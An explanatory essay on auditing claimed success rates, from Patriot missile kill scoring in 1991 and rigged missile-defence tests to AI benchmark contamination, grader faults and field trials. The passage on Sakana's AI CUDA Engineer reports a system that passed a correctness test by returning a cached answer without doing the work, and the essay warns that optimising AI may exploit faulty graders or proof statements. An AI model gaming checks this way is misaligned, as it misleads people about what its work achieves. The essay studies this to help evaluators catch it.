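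A Patriot that blew up beside a piece of wreckage, such as a falling fuel tank, could produce the same signal as one that blew up beside a warhead. By the House committee's count, crews or their computers fired at least 45 percent of the war's 158 Patriots at debris or false targets. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) cites a newspaper report that breaks this down into about 47 missiles fired at debris and 24 at empty sky, which leaves roughly 87 fired at actual Scuds.

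Even when the target was a real Scud, Patriot could record a kill after exploding too far away to be likely to destroy the warhead. The Army told the committee that Patriot had to explode within a few metres of a Scud to have a high probability of destroying the warhead. The programme office's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance, with little or no chance of a kill, and the system would still record one. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, compared the missile to a shotgun at a congressional hearing in April 1992. The pellets spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so only a ninth as many can be expected to hit the target at three times the distance, and a thirty-sixth as many at six times.

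Israeli officers learned on the first day Patriots operated in Israel that a reported hit did not always stop a Scud. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, testified at the same hearing that the batteries had reported hits on Scuds that carried on and exploded on the ground. The crews were honestly reporting what their screens showed.

A continuous recording of the radar data would have allowed analysts to check many of these signals. Sullivan and colleagues found that the Army did not normally run recorders on its Patriot units, apparently because it feared they might cause malfunctions. Lewis and Postol count only three engagements out of about 47 with digital recordings. Without a recorder, an operator had to press a button at the right moment to print what the radar was tracking. Hildreth found such printouts for only about 20 percent of the warheads that the Army claimed in its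 first assessment. The printout showed that the Patriot had detonated on its target in only one case. Additional radar data strongly suggested a hit in that case but could not prove that the warhead had been disabled.

Without recordings, the Army relied on what people remembered. Hildreth compared this with the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew mistook it for a fighter. One operator pressed the wrong button 23 times and later reported pressing the right one a few times. The ship's radar tapes showed that officers had also misremembered whether the airliner was climbing or descending. Most Patriot engagements had no such tapes to correct a crew's memory, just as most RAF sorties in 1941 had no photograph.

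### Treating no reported damage as a kill

The Army's other main evidence was that many engaged Scuds seemed to have done no damage. This evidence depended on a draft report from the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, whose author tried to work out which ground impacts came from exploding warheads. For any engagement without known warhead damage, he assumed that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in the air.

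GAO testified in April 1992 that little searching had been done to support that assumption. One engineer had worked in Saudi Arabia for five days in February 1991 and nineteen in March. He relied heavily on photographs and interviews with Patriot units, and he reached each site days or weeks after the impact, often after the crater had been filled and the debris removed. Some units had never looked for damage. His report covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements, but the programme office cited it as a source for all of them. GAO also found two events with their dates reversed and a photograph of a "disabled Scud warhead" that showed a fuel tank. The engineer had noticed these and other errors while preparing the final version.

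Hildreth found claims that conflicted with other records. For one engagement, the Army cited the laboratory's report as evidence of no damage, although American and Saudi officials had found Scud and Patriot debris in a crater. In about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, the warhead had probably been heading for open or thinly populated land, where it could have exploded without witnesses.

A lack of reported damage can still be good evidence that Patriot destroyed a warhead. The evidence is stronger where people would be more likely to report damage from a warhead that Patriot had not destroyed. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that Patriot had an even chance of destroying the warhead, that a destroyed warhead does no reportable damage, and that people would report 95 percent of live warheads exploding in a city but only 20 percent of those in the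 desert. Each entry is the chance that Patriot destroyed the warhead, given that nobody reported damage.

| Where the warhead was heading | All Scud warheads work | A quarter are duds anyway |
|---|---|---|
| City | 95% | 78% |
| Desert | 56% | 54% |

In the desert, the lack of a report barely changes the original 50 percent. If nobody searches at all, it changes nothing.

Duds were a problem for the Army's reasoning. On 19 January 1991, before Patriot was operational in Israel, a Scud hit a building in central Tel Aviv, and its warhead was found intact in a jewellery shop on the ground floor. If a battery had fired at that missile, the Army could have scored it as a kill. John Conyers, who chaired the House committee, wrote that investigators knew of Scuds with concrete instead of explosive or with broken wires in the fuse, and that the Army had scored several of these as kills.

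Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, made the best case for the ground evidence at the April hearing. A Scud warhead held 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, and people in a city could not overlook the result. He argued that if dozens had fallen in inhabited areas without catastrophic damage, something must have been stopping them. This argument has some force for Tel Aviv, where Israeli teams surveyed the damage quickly after each attack. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who had cooperated with Raytheon and generally defended Patriot, accepted it for Israel. But he told The Christian Science Monitor that the Saudi survey was too incomplete to support a similar calculation (*New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992).

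Even in Israel, something other than Patriot could have kept the damage low. *Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks in the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis, Fetter and Gronlund, 1993) lists several possible reasons, including the inaccuracy of the modified Scuds, air-raid warnings, blast-resistant housing and dud warheads. Postol had also compared the attacks on Israel before and after Patriot arrived and found somewhat more damage afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that Patriot made things worse, but it is hard to reconcile with a system that stopped 96 percent of the missiles.

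### A spreadsheet that became evidence

The programme office's first assessment also relied on a large spreadsheet listing the date, unit and outcome of each engagement. Staff at the Army's air defence school had compiled it during the war, largely by telephoning units in the Gulf and offices in the Pentagon. When GAO traced the entries back to the notes of those calls, it found that operators had several times reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. This can happen because a Scud in three pieces can look like three targets. In other cases, the notes recorded that a Scud had gone off course, but the spreadsheet listed its warhead as destroyed. Some entries had no supporting record.

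The officer who made the spreadsheet was not surprised. He told GAO that he had made it to keep himself and his colleagues informed, and had never tried to analyse or correct the data. A rough list was good enough for that purpose, but the programme office then used it to score the engagements. Hildreth estimated that the office had used spreadsheet entries to fill gaps in the other evidence in perhaps more than 80 percent of cases. The spreadsheet listed about 30 percent more warhead kills than the Army itself claimed.

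An auditor can tell whether the sources for a counted success are independent only by tracing each one back to its origin. A Patriot kill might have been recorded in an operator's report, the spreadsheet and the laboratory's survey. These could all be based on the same operator's opinion, which came from the "probable kill" on his screen, and would then be no stronger as evidence than his report alone. The spreadsheet entry could be a note of a call from him, and the laboratory's engineer had also interviewed Patriot units.

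### Three scores and no room for doubt

The Army gave each engagement one of three scores:

- **Warhead kill:** Patriot made the Scud's warhead explode, burn up or become a dud.
- **Mission kill:** Patriot diverted the Scud, and there was no significant damage in the defended area.
- **No kill:** the warhead exploded on the ground with full force and caused significant damage.

These categories are sensible for a test range, where cameras and instruments record the outcome. In Saudi Arabia, the evidence was often too weak to support any of them, but each engagement still had to be placed in one. Hildreth called the scheme "procrustean", after the robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. He also suspected that the Army tended to resolve gaps and contradictions in favour of a kill. The definitions made this easy, because a "no kill" required significant damage, so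 an engagement with no known damage had to be counted as a kill.

Hildreth proposed adding the categories "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown". In its second study, presented at the April hearing, the Army dropped the spreadsheet, gathered more records from the units, and graded its evidence as high, medium or low confidence. It scored only two engagements as unknown, which is few given the state of the Saudi evidence, but the grading was an improvement because it let auditors separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones.

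The deputy head of the programme office told GAO that "high confidence" meant only that the scorers were surer of an outcome than of the others, not that the Army was absolutely sure of it. GAO reviewed the 11 or so high-confidence warhead kills and found strong evidence for about four, such as a recovered warhead with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing that the Scud slowed sharply and debris appeared after the explosion. The evidence for the other seven was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close, or a ground report of no damage.

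Readers can estimate from the published percentages how the 44 engagements divide, but each count could be off by one or so because the Army has never released the individual scores.

| Army's score in April 1992 | Engagements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead kill, high confidence, strong evidence according to GAO | 4 | 9% |
| Warhead kill, high confidence, weaker evidence | 7 | 16% |
| Warhead kill, medium or low confidence | 12 | 27% |
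| Mission kill | 3 | 7% |
| Unknown | 2 | 5% |
| No kill (the remainder) | 16 | 36% |

### What the 9 percent measures

GAO found strong evidence of Patriot success in 9 percent of engagements with Scuds. Slate later made the common mistake of reporting this as a conclusion that Patriots destroyed only 9 percent of the Scuds they tried to engage. In the other 91 percent of engagements, Patriot may have destroyed the warhead without leaving proof. Air Vice-Marshal Carr had raised the same objection to the Butt Report, but Butt's photographs showed where the aircraft had been instead of over their targets. GAO had no comparable evidence for most Scuds, and it titled its September 1992 report *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*.

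GAO's summary may have added to the confusion by applying the 9 percent figure to two different totals. GAO refers once to 9 percent of Patriot launches, or about 14 missiles, and once to 9 percent of the engagements the Army believed were warhead kills, or about two. Sullivan and colleagues give the version that fits the other numbers, about four kills in 44 engagements.

The true figure could also be lower than 9 percent. Sullivan and colleagues could not establish from public sources whether anyone had found Patriot fragments inside a Scud warhead. According to Conyers, an Army officer in one case thought that a Patriot fragment had made a hole, but nobody had tested the metal or recovered the fragment. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Lewis and Postol, in a much-disputed analysis of television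 footage, found no clear case of a destroyed warhead anywhere.

The true success rate is therefore unknown. The records are good enough to reject the wartime claims of near-perfect success, since the Army itself withdrew those claims. The records neither support nor disprove the 52 percent figure. Israel's assessments and the large share of missiles fired at debris make a low rate more likely than a high one, though how low is a matter of judgement. Hildreth, whose report did as much as any to discredit the Army's first assessment, still wrote that the Army's claims might one day prove correct.

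### What the Army left out and how it replied

The programme office's first assessment listed the Scuds but not the total number of Patriots fired at them. Its detailed account covered only about 86 percent of the 159 missiles in GAO's count, leaving some 22 unexplained. The deputy head of the office considered the total irrelevant to Patriot's effectiveness. GAO reasonably disagreed, because a battery that needs a dozen missiles for each Scud will soon run out. During the war, a reporter asked the Pentagon about a rumour that it took five to seven Patriots to hit each Scud, and a general replied that he did not know where the figure came from. The rumour was about right by the Army's later numbers, which show 158 missiles fired for 26 successes, or about six per success. If only the four kills with strong evidence are counted, the ratio is about 40 missiles per kill.

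The assessment also counted only damage from the warhead. The Army acknowledged elsewhere that a Scud's fuel tank could wreck a building on its own, and the Israelis counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. The assessment left out the number of false targets too, although the Army had changed the software during the war to reduce them.

At the April hearing, the Army's witnesses described Patriot's record as "a miracle performance". The House committee paraphrased them as saying that they knew Patriot had been operationally successful but had no scientific proof, and that they had collected the best data they could because "it was a war, not a test range". The reply deserves some sympathy, because soldiers who were under missile attack and expected chemical warheads had more urgent things to do than press a print button or guard a crater. The Army and its contractors had also adapted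 the system to a faster missile in less than a week. But the evidence was still missing. The difficulty of collecting data is a good reason to report a wide range or no rate at all, yet the Army had given Congress a figure of 45 out of 47.

By September the Army was defending itself more boldly. Major Peter Keating, a spokesman, told The Christian Science Monitor that the second study went "beyond circumstantial evidence" because the Army had gone back to the raw data on every shot. But there were hardly any raw data for most shots. The House committee found the second study clearer and better organised than the first, but with many of the same weaknesses.

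### When a program does the scoring

Most AI benchmark scores come from an automatic grader, a program that checks a model's answer and records a pass or a fail. Like a "probable kill", a pass is evidence of success only to the extent that answers that pass the checks actually do the job. A good grader gives much better evidence than a Patriot's fuse because it can compare the answer directly with a correct one. But it can have faults, and an AI system may find them.

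One example is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used language models to write kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips, and kept improving the fastest ones. Sakana said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. A kernel counted as a success only if it produced the same output as the PyTorch version in less time.

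Within about a day, outside programmers had rerun some of the kernels and found that the largest gains were not real. One kernel was advertised as about 150 times faster than the baseline code but was actually three times slower. The checking program had run the PyTorch version first, and its correct answer was still in the chip's memory when the new kernel started. The kernel could return that answer without doing the calculation. When one programmer reversed the order, the kernel failed the check. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a way around the correctness test, along with other loopholes, and said it would strengthen the checks and revise its paper.

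Outsiders corrected Sakana's claim in a day, while the Patriot claim took more than a year to correct. This was mainly because Sakana had published the kernels, whereas the Army's studies were secret and nobody could fire the missiles again.

The case also shows why a grader that is nearly always right can be wrong about the result that matters most. Suppose a system writes 1,000 kernels, of which 999 are legitimate and run at most twice as fast as the standard version. The other one exploits a fault in the grader and appears to run 100 times faster. The grader is right 99.9 percent of the time, yet the kernel announced as the fastest is the fake one. A system that searches for the highest score will tend to find results the grader got wrong, even if nobody intends it to cheat, so the best place to start checking is an implausibly good result. AI scores need more suspicion in this respect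 than the Army's did, because Scuds did not search for weaknesses in Patriot's fuse.

Graders make less dramatic mistakes in ordinary use. Some of the faulty patches in METR's study had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. But OpenAI stopped using that benchmark partly because many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. A score can therefore be too high, too low, or about right because the two kinds of error cancel.

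An auditor can estimate the effect by having people recheck separate random samples of the passes and failures. If *s* is the reported score, *a* the share of passes that were wrong and *b* the share of failures that were really correct, the corrected score is *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*. With a score of 80 percent, a tenth of the passes wrong and a quarter of the failures correct, the result is 72 + 5, or 77 percent. The samples have to be large enough, because even if people recheck 50 passes and find no mistakes, up to about 6 percent of all the passes could still be wrong, at the 95 percent confidence level. A random sample will also probably miss a single spectacular fake like the one above, so the auditor should check the top results separately.

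### Proofs that anyone can recheck

Mathematics allows much stronger evidence. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof in complete detail. Its kernel, a small program unrelated to the kernels on graphics chips, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. A reader who doubts the result can download the files and rerun the check.

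The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies published their proofs on 23 November 2026, with Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called the theorem the year's most important result in his field "for now" in his post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are very long sums that differ only in their plus and minus signs. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant. The companies' models proved that there is no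 quick way to calculate the permanent over ordinary numbers, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

A benchmark's tests cover a limited number of cases, so a wrong answer may happen to pass them all. The Lean check covers tables of every size and every method of calculation that the theorem describes. A competitor can also run it without access to the model, which makes it independent of the developer in a way that few AI results are.

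People still have to check whether the formal statement means VP ≠ VNP, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes that statement. A statement that no method works within *n*² steps, for example, would be far weaker than one that rules out *n*², *n*³ and every other polynomial. The number system matters too. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. Readers also have to follow the definitions the statement uses, including some of Lean's own conventions. In its standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the whole numbers.

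The reader should also check what the proof assumes. Lean accepts extra axioms if the author declares them, and it allows a placeholder for a missing step, but a single command lists every axiom a proof depends on and reveals any use of the placeholder. These checks usually take far less time than following the proof. A mathematician who did not write the formal statement is the best person to do them, because AI systems can exploit a faulty statement much as Sakana's system exploited a faulty test. If a slip in a definition makes a hard problem easy, a model may well find the easy proof, and Lean will correctly accept it even though the theorem it proves is not the intended one.

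## Comparing the conditions of the test with the conditions of use

A real, correctly counted success can still be a poor guide to how a system will perform in use if the test was easier than real use. On 10 June 1984, a US Army interceptor struck a mock nuclear warhead high over the Pacific. Ten years later, GAO confirmed the collision but also found that the Pentagon had made the target easier to see and had not told Congress.

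### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Until the 1980s, American missile interceptors carried nuclear explosives because they could not get close enough to destroy an incoming warhead any other way. The Army designed the Homing Overlay Experiment (HOE) to find out whether an interceptor could guide itself into a collision instead. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article in The Eagle by the Army's own missile-defence historians, describes the test. A target missile was launched from California towards Kwajalein Atoll, about 4,500 miles away. About twenty minutes later, after radar had detected the target, the interceptor launched from the atoll to meet it above the atmosphere. An infrared sensor detected the target's heat, a computer calculated its path, and just before impact the interceptor opened a 13-foot net of metal spokes.

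The Army flew the experiment four times in 1983 and 1984. The first three interceptors missed, and the fourth hit its target head-on at a combined speed of more than four miles per second. "We tried to hit a bullet with a bullet and it worked," said Amoretta Hoeber, a senior Army official. President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", the year before the hit, and its supporters needed evidence that missile defence was possible.

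In August 1993 The New York Times reported that the Army had rigged the fourth test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, project scientists told The New York Times that the aim was to keep hundreds of millions of dollars coming from Congress. One anonymous source said a beacon on the target had signalled its position to a receiver on the interceptor. Former officials denied this. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, they objected that the interceptor carried no such receiver and that homing on a radio signal would have required a different guidance system. They said this system would have had to work on its first flight, and many of the contractor's engineers would have had to know about the deception.

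GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Army did have a deception plan, but a different one, which was to make a near miss look like a hit in order to influence Soviet views of American missile defences. According to Stars and Stripes' *Star Wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive Soviets* (1994), the plan was to load the target with explosives that would go off even if the interceptor missed. The plan covered the first two flights, but both interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Some of the deception hardware stayed on the target afterwards, but GAO concluded that it had not interfered with the tests.

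GAO largely cleared the Army over the fourth flight. It found that the data were consistent with a collision, and that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. The interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor, and the target carried a radar beacon only so that people on the ground could track it. GAO found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress when it reported a success.

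But the Pentagon had brightened the target. The Army heated it before launch and had it fly partly side-on, so that the sensor saw a larger warm surface. These steps raised its infrared signal to 2.1 times the realistic level that the Army had first proposed. The brightness of a distant object falls with the square of its distance, so a sensor can detect a target 2.1 times as bright from about 1.45 times as far away, if nothing else limits it. Suppose the sensor could just find the brightened target at 400 miles. It would find the original at about 276 miles, and at four miles per second the time left for steering would fall from 100 seconds to 69. The 400 miles is invented, but the ratio does not depend on it.

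GAO considered it reasonable to warm the target and turn it sideways, because the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. The change was reasonable for an experiment. After three misses, the engineers still didn't know whether an interceptor could steer itself into a collision at all, and a target too faint to find would have left that question unanswered again. However, the target was supposed to represent a Soviet warhead, and the Soviet Union would not have warmed its warheads or turned them sideways. The test therefore supported the claim that hit-to-kill interception was possible, but gave much weaker support to any claim about stopping a Soviet attack. Members of Congress could not see this difference without knowing about the target.

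Neither side acknowledged the whole finding. Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the investigation, told The New York Times that he still believed the changes to the target were part of a pattern of deception. Thirteen years later, The Eagle quoted GAO at length on the harmless beacon but omitted the infrared enhancement.

Later missile-defence tests raised a related problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a long-standing critic of these systems, describes in a paper on test decoys how a newer interceptor picks out the warhead among other objects. The defenders give it "reference data" on how each object should look in flight, and its software compares that data with its sensor readings. In a test, the people who build the target can supply accurate data, but an attacker has good reason to make the data wrong.

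### Sergeant York and the Bradley

HOE had no opponent who could respond. The Sergeant York was a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion to protect its tanks and troops against helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Ford Aerospace built the guns under a schedule that put much of the testing after the start of production. The gun had shown numerous faults since its first prototypes, but only a test against simulated attackers in 1985 demonstrated that it could not cope with helicopters.

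Between December 1984 and May 1985, the Army tested production guns against the contract's specifications. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the guns met or exceeded 141 of 163 specifications, or 87 percent. Some of the 22 they missed were serious. The mechanism that powered and aimed the gun ran for 36 hours between failures, far short of the required 260. A seller could still have quoted the 87 percent accurately despite these shortfalls.

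The operational test, from April to June 1985, was the first to try the gun on a realistic battlefield. Helicopters stayed beyond its range and fired at the troops it was supposed to protect. The gun shot down few of the helicopters, and the defending force suffered heavy losses. In the contract tests, which measured the gun's performance under controlled conditions, enemy pilots could not choose where to fight.

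Ford Aerospace's warranty also covered only performance in controlled tests. The company had to correct, at no extra cost, any failure to meet the specifications in those tests, but it did not guarantee that the gun would work in combat. The gun could therefore have met the warranty's terms and still posed no real threat to helicopters.

The Army's evaluators disagreed about what the operational test showed. They had 51 valid half-hour trials, and were to judge the gun effective if losses were 27 to 36 percent lower than with the Vulcan, the gun it would replace. The Army's experimentation centre thought 51 trials too few, gave more weight to over 1,200 separate chances to engage an aircraft, and judged the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency removed the trials in which the aircraft had posed no threat and found that the gun met the standard. Removing them had some logic,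 because the gun could not reduce losses when no aircraft threatened the troops, but it made a small sample smaller. The 1,200 chances were a larger sample, though they provided less evidence than their number suggests because those within one trial shared the same crew, terrain and tactics.

The newly created DOT&E reviewed the same data for the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger. It found that the gun was somewhat better than the Vulcan but did not adequately protect the force. The gun also missed the Army's requirement that it be available 90 percent of the time, reaching 64 percent at best in the test. That figure excluded time spent waiting for parts and paperwork. Including it, the Army's test agency estimated availability at 33 percent, which is closer to what a commander at the front would have experienced.

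Weinberger cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64. He told reporters that it offered only "marginal improvements" and was not worth the additional cost, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). The Los Angeles Times editorial *Shooting Down a Loser*, published the same week, put government spending by then at $1.8 billion. GAO had found the same shortage of operational tests before production in several other weapons, including the B-1B bomber.

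James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the Pentagon, wanted the Army to test the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle, by firing real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded as they would be in combat. In his memoir *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), he accuses the Army of filling the fuel tanks with water and using Romanian rockets with weaker warheads than the Soviet ones. Much of the danger to a crew comes after a weapon penetrates the armour, when fuel burns or ammunition explodes. Water in the tanks would hide the risk of a fuel fire, because it doesn't burn and it puts out sparks.

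Burton was a party to this dispute, and the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had its own case. It preferred small, controlled tests that isolated one effect at a time, because these improved its computer models of damage. It argued that firing a large missile into a fully loaded vehicle would destroy an expensive machine to confirm what everyone expected. Small tests are a sensible way to study how armour fails, but they cannot replace a test of what happens to the crew. After Congress intervened, the Army did fire at combat-loaded Bradleys, and it later gave the vehicle more armour and an inner lining to catch fragments.

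### How much a perfect record proves

Expensive weapons are tested only a few times, and sellers often report that every test succeeded. If the tests are independent and the system's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is *p*^*n*. Analysts usually rule out any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5 percent. Setting *p*^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the lowest remaining rate, 0.05^(1/*n*), which is called the 95 percent lower bound.

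| Successes in a row, with no failures | 95 percent lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A system that fails nearly half the time could still succeed in five tests out of five. Its true success rate may well be much higher, but five tests are too few to show it. A seller who wants to claim 99 percent reliability needs about 300 tests without a failure, which few weapons programmes could afford.

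HOE missed on its first three flights and hit on the fourth. Treating all four as trials of one unchanged system gives a lower bound of about 1 percent on the success rate. This is too harsh, because the engineers learned from each miss and the fourth interceptor benefited. Counting only the last flight gives a lower bound of 5 percent, which is too generous, since the Army would presumably have kept trying until it got a hit. Either way, the flights proved that an interception was possible but left the success rate almost entirely unknown.

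The bound also depends on the tests being independent. Ten flights with the same target on the same path in the same weather are closer to one test repeated than to ten separate tests. The bound also holds only for the conditions tested. If a system passes ten out of ten tests in clear weather, but half of its real use will be in cloud, its lower bound is 74 percent in clear weather and zero in cloud, where it hasn't been tested. Across all use, the tests support only half of 74, or 37 percent. An engineer may have good reasons to expect the system to work in cloud, but then the claim rests on those reasons rather than on the test record.

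### Problems a model has already seen

AI benchmarks usually have hundreds of tasks, so small samples are less of a problem. Their conditions can still be easier than real use. The most familiar reason is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's problems or answers appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its problems come from public software projects. The correct fixes have been online for years, alongside discussions and release notes, whereas a customer's new bug has no published fix.

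In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark. It had tested whether three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had memorized the problems. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training and no longer showed meaningful progress in real software work.

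One of its examples shows how contamination can combine with a faulty scoring rule. A problem from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, had hidden tests that required a new setting called "edit_only". The problem description never included that name, so a programmer working from the description alone would almost certainly have failed. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced a setting with that name.

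OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing hard ones that an earlier model had not solved consistently. At least 59 percent of them, or about 82, had tests that could reject a correct solution. Those 82 make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that works only from the descriptions is unlikely to score much above 84 percent, though it could pass some faulty tests by luck. Above that level, a higher score may be a reason for more suspicion.

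The size of the inflation is hard to measure. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, but 25 of the 100 leaked into its training data. If it solved all 25 from memory, it solved 55 of the other 75, or about 73 percent. That is the worst case for a leak of that size, because a strong model could have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. Contamination makes a score unreliable as a measure of skill, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the skill. Testers can get a cleaner measurement by using unpublished problems or problems written after the model's training data ends.

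### The model shown and the model sold

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, which it had not yet released. It reported that o3 scored just over 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had written with OpenAI's funding. OpenAI said that no other model then available had reached 2 percent. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI ran its own test, and the released model scored about 10 percent.

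Epoch AI offered three innocent explanations for the difference in scores. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, meaning the software and tools around the model. It might also have let the model do more computation on each problem, and it had said in the December presentation that the 25 percent came from an "aggressive" computation setting. Finally, the two tests used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's.

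The choice of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. Ten percent of 290 problems is 29, and 25 percent of 180 is 45. If the larger set includes all 180 original problems, the released model solved at most 29 of them, or 16 percent.

The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, had tested the December version and reported that the released o3 was a different model, adapted for products and given less computing power. On the foundation's hidden puzzles, the December version scored 76 percent in the cheaper of two settings, and the released model scored 53 percent at medium effort. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had made the released version faster and cheaper to run. Most customers would want that, since few could pay for the December settings.

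OpenAI's own December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, as Kyle Wiggers pointed out in TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025). The 25 percent score was very likely a true result for the system that produced it, but it became misleading when people applied it to a product with the same name. A buyer needs the score of the version on sale, at a setting the buyer can afford, and should treat any earlier score as a prototype's.

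### Field trials and the clock

GAO has called operational testing the primary way, short of war, to predict how a weapon will perform. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a field trial, in which people use the system for their own work and someone measures the results. METR ran one with software developers in early 2025 and published the results as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

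Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Random assignment matters because programmers who choose for themselves may save AI for the tasks that suit it, which would mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the task.

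Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. The recorded task times were 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer.

This result is now useful mainly as evidence of how unreliable self-reports can be. The programmers had no product to sell and had just done the work themselves, yet on average they got the direction of the effect wrong. Like the bomber crews of 1941, they were sincere but mistaken. Surveys that ask employees to estimate how many hours AI saves them have the same weakness, whatever the true saving is.

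METR's study is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers today. The models it tested are long out of date. Its conditions were also unusual, because the participants already knew their large projects well and so had less to gain from help than newcomers would. METR warned against extending the result to other programmers or later tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. This time the estimates pointed towards a speed-up. With AI, ten programmers from the first study took 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

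The study design had stopped working because the tools had become too useful. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. AI probably helped most with the missing tasks, so the study probably underestimated the time saved. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data could not show by how much. The models have improved a great deal since then, so quoting the 19 percent slowdown as a fact about current AI is the same mistake as relying on a prototype's score when buying a product.

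### Conditions to compare

For any reported test, a reader can set these conditions beside those of the intended use:

- The target or task. Testers may have made it brighter, simpler or more clearly described than the ones the system will meet.
- The opponent, if there is one, and whether it could keep its distance, use decoys or change tactics.
- What the system knew in advance, from data about the target to benchmark answers in its training data.
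- The version and its settings, including the scaffold, the computing power per task and the price.
- The people operating it. Typical users may have less skill than the developer's staff, or know the work better and need less help.
- Whatever could make a failure worse, such as live fuel and ammunition in a vehicle, or access to real files and accounts for an AI agent.
- Time lost to repairs, waiting, checking and correction, which a test may leave out.
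- The surroundings, such as weather and terrain, or the size and age of a software project.
- How anyone knows the result, whether from a clock and a log or from the impressions of the people involved.

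## Finding the results that were left out

A result can be correctly counted, well documented and obtained under realistic conditions, and still mislead if it is the best of several and nobody publishes the others. An auditor who checks only the published result may find nothing wrong with it. The inflation comes from selecting the best result, so the auditor needs a list of everything the seller tested.

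### The best of several equal versions

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a chatbot on a leaderboard scored by users' votes. Each score contains some random error, whose typical size is called the standard error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value. A developer who publishes only that score overstates how good the chatbot is, even though the votes are real.

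Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, scores models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. After 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, or about 8 points on this scale, if there are no ties.

| Equal versions tested | Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors | In leaderboard points |
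|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
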